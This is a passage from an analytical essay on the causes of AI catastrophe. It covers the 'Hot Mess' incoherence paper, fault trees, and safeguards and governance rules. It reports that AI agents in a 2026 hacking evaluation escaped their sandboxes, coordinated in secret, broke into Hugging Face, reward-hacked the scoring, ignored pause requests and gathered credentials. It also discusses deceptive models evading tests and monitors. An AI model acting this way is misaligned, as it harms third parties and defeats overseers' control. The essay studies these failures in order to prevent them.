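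Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern but Llama 3 models didn't. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so they learned where the lowest point was before they could reliably reach it. The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but the impressions of 11 people are weak evidence about AI.

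Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. A model's bias can come both from a gap between its behaviour and its training objective and from a gap between that objective and what people wanted. These gaps correspond closely to Yudkowsky's technical and philosophical failures. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the right answers were known, so their experiments can't show how often developers choose the wrong objective. They worry that bias from this second gap will dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

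### Why a reliable model can count as incoherent

The measure behaves oddly on a test that a program either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of attempts that pass. The average result is p and the target is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to an error of 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the error gives:

Error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

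| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that passes 90% of the time counts as nine times as incoherent as one that passes 10% of the time, although their variance is the same. The measure describes the first model's rare failures fairly, because they depart from what it usually does, but it would be misleading as a description of the model as a whole.

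This affects the programming results most directly, since they use the same formula. o3-mini performed badly overall and started with the lowest error-incoherence. As it took more actions, its score went up and its error-incoherence rose more steeply than any other model's. Some of that pattern may result from the arithmetic of the formula.

In the programming results generally, errors increased with the number of actions. On a single test, more failures would lower error-incoherence, contrary to the main finding. Errors and error-incoherence can rise together only because each problem has several tests. For example, a model that always passes one test and always fails another has a total error of 1 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If it instead passes one test half the time and the other 40% of the time, its total error rises slightly to 1.1, but its variance is 0.49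 and its error-incoherence is 45%.

The results on model size come from multiple-choice questions and the imitation task, for which the researchers used other versions of the measure. The formula doesn't apply exactly to those versions, but a similar effect might explain part of the increase in incoherence on hard questions, since larger models also answer more of those correctly. It can't explain the results on easy questions, where larger models were both more accurate and less incoherent.

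Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence. They consider this useful because it lets them compare models of different ability, but comparisons between strong and weak models remain hard to interpret. Their best protection against this problem is comparing long and short attempts at the same task, since the two groups had similar scores. They also report bias and variance separately. They don't calculate error-incoherence for the simplest right-or-wrong measure of multiple-choice error because, they say, this version of bias and variance doesn't average properly over many questions.

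### Criticisms and replies

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan. But a very capable model might make tiny errors that came almost entirely from variance, and RobertM saw no reason to feel safer about such a model. He also thought the abstract reported the results on model size selectively, since larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. He added that the small models in the imitation task missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about their goals.

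The researchers accepted part of this criticism. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". One author admitted in a reply that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team rewrote the post. But he defended the paper, arguing that the effect of length was very robust and that greater intelligence didn't consistently make errors more coherent. He also thought a model with high variance and low bias would be safer, because any goal it wrongly pursued would differ between copies and change over time.

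They disagreed most about deception. RobertM complained that the paper assumes AI systems won't hide their goals. The author replied that a system that did so would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. RobertM told another commenter that deceptive systems would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring them. The author is right about the definition, but RobertM's point matters more for the experiments, because their results would not reveal a system that behaved well on every benchmark while it waited for power.

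*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about length. A few lines of reasoning may make only one answer to a multiple-choice question look plausible, while a page may do so for any of the four. Short attempts would then agree more often than long ones, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the explanation concerns the question itself. The explanation seems less convincing for programming, where there is no short list of answers.

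*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines, in a single figure, erratic failures with different causes and remedies. If so, even a reliable estimate of it would only partly help someone choose a safeguard.

### From benchmark errors to catastrophes

To measure bias, researchers need to know the right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals, the kinds that matter in most stories about an AI takeover.

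The balance between bias and variance also changes when many copies act at once. Suppose one copy's error is 90% variance and 10% squared bias, and 1,000 copies act independently on the same reservoir, so their errors add up. Random errors mostly cancel out, as they do when several answers are averaged, so the variance of the total grows only in proportion to the number of copies, to 900 (1,000 × 0.9). Consistent errors all push the same way, so their contribution grows with the square of the number of copies, to 100,000 (1,000² × 0.1). Error-incoherence therefore falls from 90% for one copy to less than 1% for the group.

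A study of single agents can show mostly erratic errors even if consistent ones would do nearly all the damage when many copies of the model are running. Erratic errors could still cause a catastrophe where one error is enough, for instance in a system that controls nuclear weapons, or where the copies' errors aren't independent. Such studies are useful evidence about how one model is likely to fail on a long task, but much weaker evidence about which cause would lie behind a catastrophe.

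### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many copies of a model acted toward the same end while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but agents found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

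METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

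Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The agents' conduct during that week is therefore better documented than the company's decisions before and after it, for which OpenAI is the main source. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

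The set-up had several faults. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and the agents could get out through undiscovered security flaws in it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from agents being stuck.

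People had also seen signs of trouble. OpenAI says in its technical report that in late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to link unusual activity to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After the shared service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the breakdown didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

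A stronger sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI found that training had reinforced reward hacking, particularly probing for hidden files and evaluation code. This behaviour had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. During the break-in, one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as arguably unauthorised, then noted that it might still lead to the solution. Another stopped because of a similar concern, but a third told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one agent declined to take part.

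The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already gotten the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they kept looking for a way around that check, but OpenAI's version of the program didn't include it.

Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is empirical evidence for instrumental convergence, which had rested largely on theory. The setting weakens that evidence, because hacking tests require agents to gain access, and agents doing other work might have had less use for it.

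The agents responsible had also reasoned for an exceptionally long time, and Hägele and colleagues would expect the most erratic errors under those conditions. The agents showed some disorder, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause, but many of them pursued the same unwanted aim for days. This persistence fits the exception for badly chosen training objectives better than the prediction of industrial accidents.

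The break-in counts as failed friendliness under the ordered questions in the previous section. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and the company had seriously tried to contain the agents, though a strict reader might see neglect in the decision to continue after the June alert. The flaws in the shared service let the agents out but didn't make them attack anyone. Training had taught them to seek a high score by almost any route, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agents were also largely indifferent to Hugging Face, whose interests seldom changed what they did.

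OpenAI's remedies address both the set-up and the agents' goals. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed training runs, and began building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It also centralised its incident response and used more computing power to monitor agents' written reasoning. The only measure aimed at changing the agents' goals was setting stricter alignment requirements at every stage of a model's development.

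### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

The set-up probably caused more of the harm here. If a test tells a model to attack a practice target, and a wrong setting gives it access to a real organisation, the model may mistake the organisation for the target. It would then be doing the task it was given, and the correct setting would have prevented the harm. The cause is therefore a bug, at least loosely, because the fault lies in the configuration around the model.

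The answer changes if a model carried on despite good evidence that its target was real. A correct setting would still have prevented the breach, but the model would have the same problem as OpenAI's agents and might cause harm elsewhere. The three breaches may also have different causes.

Anthropic's response suggests that it didn't blame the configuration alone. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations, which limits the damage a faulty test can do. It also said it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, a step that concerns what the models learn.

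These two events are part of a larger pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't tell from this count how common misaligned agents are compared with malicious people or faulty chips, because METR looked only for misbehaving agents. The 2025 espionage campaign, for example, wouldn't belong on such a list if the agents did what their users wanted.

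### Whether accidents have one main contributor

Turchin and Denkenberger describe the main contributor to an accident as the one "whose failure or malevolence is the direct cause", and recommend focusing prevention on that contributor. The agents' conduct was the direct cause of the Hugging Face break-in. But the break-in would probably not have happened if the shared service had been secure, if the test had given stuck agents an acceptable way to stop, or if staff had ended the run in June. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

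A fault tree shows when it makes sense to look for a main contributor. Some accidents happen if any one of several things goes wrong. Suppose three independent faults, with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 1%, can each cause such an accident. The total risk is about 11.8%. Halving the largest probability reduces it to 6.9%, while halving one of the others reduces it only to 11.3%. Turchin and Denkenberger's advice is clearly right in this case.

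Other accidents require several safeguards to fail together. If the same three probabilities describe safeguards that must all fail, the risk is one in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01). Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk, so it makes sense to start with the safeguard that is easiest to improve, even if it isn't the least reliable.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like the second kind of accident, but its failures weren't independent. A company that underestimates its models may both build weak sandboxes and dismiss early alerts. The underestimate would then be a kind of main contributor, though it would be a human error rather than a fault in the model.

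The Anthropic breaches fit Turchin and Denkenberger's claim better, if the models took their targets for part of the exercise. Two events can't establish what is true of most accidents, but they show that the direct cause isn't always the easiest to fix. OpenAI could restrict internet access quickly, while changing what its models have learned to pursue is still a research problem.

Better sandboxes might have prevented this break-in, but agents that will do almost anything for a score could cause a different accident wherever they are used. Failed friendliness, the direct cause, is therefore a more useful label for the event than weak security, though both were equally necessary for it to happen.

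### What experts expected in 2021

No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of the relative weight of the causes still depend partly on opinion. In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several scenarios. The averages were:

| Scenario | Mean probability |
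| --- | --- |
| One system quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over | 16% |
| Systems that learned to seek influence during training take over | 16% |
| Systems pursuing measurable proxies gradually take control from people | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. They are shares of the total risk, not estimates of its size. Someone who thought the total risk of an AI catastrophe was 10% and agreed with the first figure would put the probability of a sudden takeover by one system at 1.6%.

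The three takeover scenarios, which got about half the total, mostly involve systems whose goals differ from what their builders wanted. The first could have almost any cause, since it describes how fast a system gains power but barely explains why its goal is wrong. The second resembles Yudkowsky's technical failure, because the systems learn to value influence that their designers never meant them to have. The third is clearly failed friendliness, because the systems pursue proxies such as reported crimes instead of safety. War and misuse are mostly unfriendliness, but a war could also start by accident.

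The averages suggest that these researchers didn't consider any one scenario dominant, but they don't show how much the researchers disagreed. A mean of 16% could come from everyone answering 16%, or from half answering 32% and the others zero. People who work on AI safety may also take misaligned systems more seriously than other experts do, since that concern brings many of them into the field.

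The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and five years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. No newer survey appears to have asked experts to divide the risk this way. The survey also had no separate category for hardware and software faults, so a respondent who expected a bug to cause the catastrophe would probably have had to choose "other".

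## Choosing safeguards when there are several causes

Neither the incidents of 2026 nor the expert survey of 2021 points to a single dominant cause, so developers and governments have to divide their efforts. This is complicated because some safeguards protect against several causes, while others reduce one risk and increase another.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent and then uses its power to cause a global catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces such diagrams to the nuclear industry. In Barrett and Baum's tree, six conditions must all hold:

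- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

An "and" gate joins these conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The causes are listed under the fourth condition, where an "or" gate joins five ways to fail. The builders may not try to make the goals safe. Their theory may be wrong, as when a chess-playing AI hoards the world's resources to play better chess. A coding error or hardware glitch may make a sound design fail. An adversary, such as a rogue member of the team, may interfere. The fifth branch covers any other cause.

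These branches roughly match the four causes. Making no attempt and sabotage both belong to unfriendliness, a wrong theory is roughly failed friendliness, and faulty implementation includes bugs. Indifference has no branch of its own. The chess-playing AI is indifferent to people, but Barrett and Baum treat it as a case of wrong theory.

Engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a combination of failures that is enough to cause an accident, but would not be if any one were removed. One set might contain a coding error and the other five conditions, and another might contain a saboteur and the same five. Checking the code for errors would prevent the first combination but not the second, while working containment would prevent both.

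Barrett and Baum didn't estimate any probabilities, because they considered many of them highly uncertain. They were also unsure how some branches fit together, and labelled one gate "AND/OR?". It combines failures of four kinds of measures that builders could take before an AI starts improving itself: giving it a safe goal, keeping the goal stable, leaving the AI open to later training, and any other measures. If any one measure is enough, the builders fail only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, they fail when any one does.

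Suppose the builders use four measures, each with an independent 50% chance of failing. Their overall chance of failure is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if one working measure is enough, and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, if all four must work. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing wouldn't show which figure applies.

The tree also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't involve a self-improving superintelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar limitation in the wider literature on catastrophic AI risk, which is hard to use for prioritizing safeguards.

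### Reducing one risk and raising another

Suppose that, with present safeguards, unfriendliness has a 4% chance of leading to a catastrophe, failed friendliness 6%, bugs 1% and indifference 5%. These figures are invented. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.95), or 15.1%.

| Situation | Unfriendliness | Failed friendliness | Bugs | Indifference | Total |
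| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present safeguards | 4% | 6% | 1% | 5% | 15.1% |
| New measure halves failed friendliness | 4% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 12.4% |
| Same measure also doubles unfriendliness | 8% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 16.1% |

In the last row, the measure works as its designers hoped but raises the total risk. It reduces the total risk only if unfriendliness stays below about 7%. A company that tracked only failed friendliness would report the same success whether the total risk fell or rose.

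The calculation counts some catastrophes twice if the causes overlap. The smile maximizer, for example, is a case of both failed friendliness and indifference. Suppose four of the five percentage points for indifference come from systems like it. Those four points are also among the six for failed friendliness, so the two causes together account for seven points (6 + 5 − 4), and the total is 11.6% instead of 15.1%.

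Overlap also changes how much a safeguard helps. If halving failed friendliness halves the shared cases too, the total falls from 11.6% to 8.8%, a reduction of about 24%, compared with 18% for the same measure in the table. Anyone using these figures therefore has to decide first whether indifference is a separate cause or a description of cases that the other causes already cover.

### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

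Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that something like the case in the table's last row could happen with methods for aligning AI. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They call such a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity because power would help with its own goals. An aligned AGI would carry out its operators' plans, which might include setting up a dictatorship. Misuse on this scale requires a good deal of alignment, since a would-be dictator can't do much with a system that ignores orders. On a smaller scale, the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented login credentials. A model that was more honest with its users would have saved them time.

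Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but they describe the conflict as an avoidable trade-off that varies with the context and the technique. The trade-off depends largely on whose wishes the system follows, since an AI that does whatever its user asks is more useful to a criminal than one that also refuses to hurt other people.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. The revision's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and minimizing harm is another of its five core values. The two conflict whenever a user intends harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

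A model that refuses to help criminals may still obey the company that decides what it refuses. If it refused the company too, its developers might be unable to correct a mistake in its goal. Protecting against a malicious developer can therefore conflict with protecting against failed friendliness.

The trade-off matters less if misaligned AI is unlikely to seize power. Sharadin gives a reason to think it is unlikely, arguing that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power and that seeking extreme power has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover might have only minor drawbacks for a vastly superior AI, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They add that an AI could seek power as a sideline while pursuing its goal more directly, just as people who drink enough water still look after their health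 in other ways. They set Gallow's doubts aside because his paper mostly concerns single decisions, while a takeover would take a long series of them.

Another objection is that training may produce habits that particular situations trigger, with no consistent goal behind them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects useful habits, which could include seeking power. They also expect any system that deserves to be called AGI to be able to plan. These replies are plausible but depend on assumptions about systems that don't exist yet, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that establishing the argument would require extensive empirical evidence.

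Defenders might be able to counter misuse with aligned AI of their own. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that if several people had access to an AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. To reduce that danger, they recommend robustness, good governance and AI control, which means restricting what a system can do in case its goals are bad. Control largely avoids the trade-off because confining an AI to a sandbox doesn't make it more obedient.

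### Openness, decentralization and timing

Publishing an AI system helps outsiders find its bugs, but it also helps people who want to misuse it. Developers can reduce this conflict by being selective about what they publish and when. For example, they can wait to describe a security flaw until they have repaired it, since a short delay does outsiders little harm. This doesn't work for published weights, because nobody can recall the copies or make their owners install a repair. Publishing test results and incident reports instead of weights therefore brings some of the benefits of openness at lower risk, although outsiders will miss faults they could find only by running the model.

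Decentralized systems resist single faults, but their parts may come into conflict. Suppose a country replaces one AI that has a 1% chance of a disastrous fault with ten independent AIs that each have the same chance. All ten are almost certain not to fail at once. But ten systems form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 0.1% chance of a disastrous conflict, the chance of at least one is about 4.4%, which is higher than the original 1% risk. Agreed rules between the systems could lower the risk of conflict if they didn't depend on a central controller whose failure would affect all the systems.

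Timing creates another conflict. Barrett and Baum report an argument that an AI built earlier would be easier to contain, because less advanced hardware and programming tools would slow its self-improvement. But its builders would have less time to work out a safe goal. Some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety before anyone starts such a system. Requiring one would guard against mistakes of theory but delay the teams that complied, so a less careful team might finish first.

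Barrett and Baum suggest that brain-computer interfaces might help humans keep up with AI, but people with enhanced abilities might also build unsafe AI.

### Safeguards that act whatever the cause

A barrier between an AI and the rest of the world can work without anyone knowing why the AI is dangerous. In the example with four independent causes, a barrier that stopped half of all catastrophes would lower the total risk from 15.1% to 7.6%, while eliminating failed friendliness would lower it only to 9.7%. But few barriers work equally well against every cause. If malicious builders didn't install the barrier, and it stopped half the catastrophes from the other three causes, the total risk would be 9.6%.

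Limits on access are the most direct barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it runs them in sandboxes inside further layers of isolation. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, so that engineers can find weaknesses first. Isolation limits the damage from a bad goal, a bug or a saboteur's hidden instruction. But it becomes harder as a model reaches more people, because customers want AI that can use their files and the internet. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment and other controls.

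Staged deployment gives developers a chance to find problems while few people depend on a system. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. But a small trial can miss rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, a model handling 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times. Trials also reveal little about an AI that behaves well until its release, and someone who steals the weights can skip the remaining stages.

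Monitoring can catch some of what trials miss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The checks add an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

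An hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but too slow for an AI that could do irreversible damage in minutes. Monitoring also works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves out its intention to cheat.

Incident reports let one company learn from another's accident, whatever caused it. They can't prevent the first accident of a given kind, and they are useless if nobody acts on them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about unusual activity but let the test continue. Companies may also hesitate to report failures that could drive customers away, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

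Recovery plans can keep a disaster from becoming permanent when prevention fails. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse recovery separately from prevention because a civilization that survives a severe disaster may be able to rebuild, but they warn that recovery and prevention may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a backup control room doesn't help much if it uses the power grid that failed. Recovery is also far harder if a hostile or indifferent AI is still in control, and impossible after extinction.

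A more drastic option is to limit how capable AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes common limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that even an aligned system could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

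Such limits need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies divide text into tokens differently (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total prediction error of 91 on a logarithmic scale. The first divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its average error is 0.70 per token. The second divides it into 182 tokens, so its average is 0.50. The second model would have lower perplexity and wrongly look much more advanced.

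Measuring the error per character would remove this problem. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and measuring per character wouldn't fix that. OpenAI has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Outsiders can't check the perplexity figures it has published because they come from its internal code, and a limit that nobody can verify would restrain cautious companies more than reckless ones.

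### What current rules cover

Company rules often depend on what a model can do, regardless of why it might do harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the framework covers an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

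Rules based on ability can cover several causes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical cyber level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. That ability is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or the model uses it to cheat on a test. But the five conditions exclude many other dangers, such as a bug that shuts off a city's water, which involves no novel ability, and gradual disempowerment, which would be hard to measure.

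The framework also covers misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, welcomes this but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. It adds that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The April 2025 version appears to have still been in force in December 2026, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. There was also a dispute about who would apply it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

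Anthropic relies more on written assessments of risk. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and sets requirements for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports, including external review. A Risk Report can, in principle, discuss any of the four causes, so the format is more flexible than a fixed list of abilities. But Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and it can't bind other companies. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are in a separate section.

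The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three mostly concern unfriendliness, although a misaligned AI could also manipulate people. Loss of control covers much of failed friendliness and indifference. The code has no separate category for bugs, so it covers them mainly through incident reporting and where they contribute to one of the four risks.

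OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the code and Californian law. It has sections on manipulation, loss of control, security, and reporting incidents to outsiders, so it covers more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework, which covers three abilities. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, which leaves out some of the people most likely to build a harmful system deliberately.

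OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal of 28 September 2026, concerns an earlier stage. It would require structured safety documents before the company continued any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

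OpenAI's proposal deals most directly with failed friendliness. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, the company would use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and would check whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them. Some other measures work against several causes. The company would keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and training would pause automatically if staff didn't respond to a priority alert in time.

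For each safety case, someone outside the training team would write a dissenting report looking for gaps in the argument. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. This should help against neglect, because one worried leader could stop a run that the others wanted to continue. It would help much less if the leaders wanted to cause harm, since only people inside the company have vetoes.
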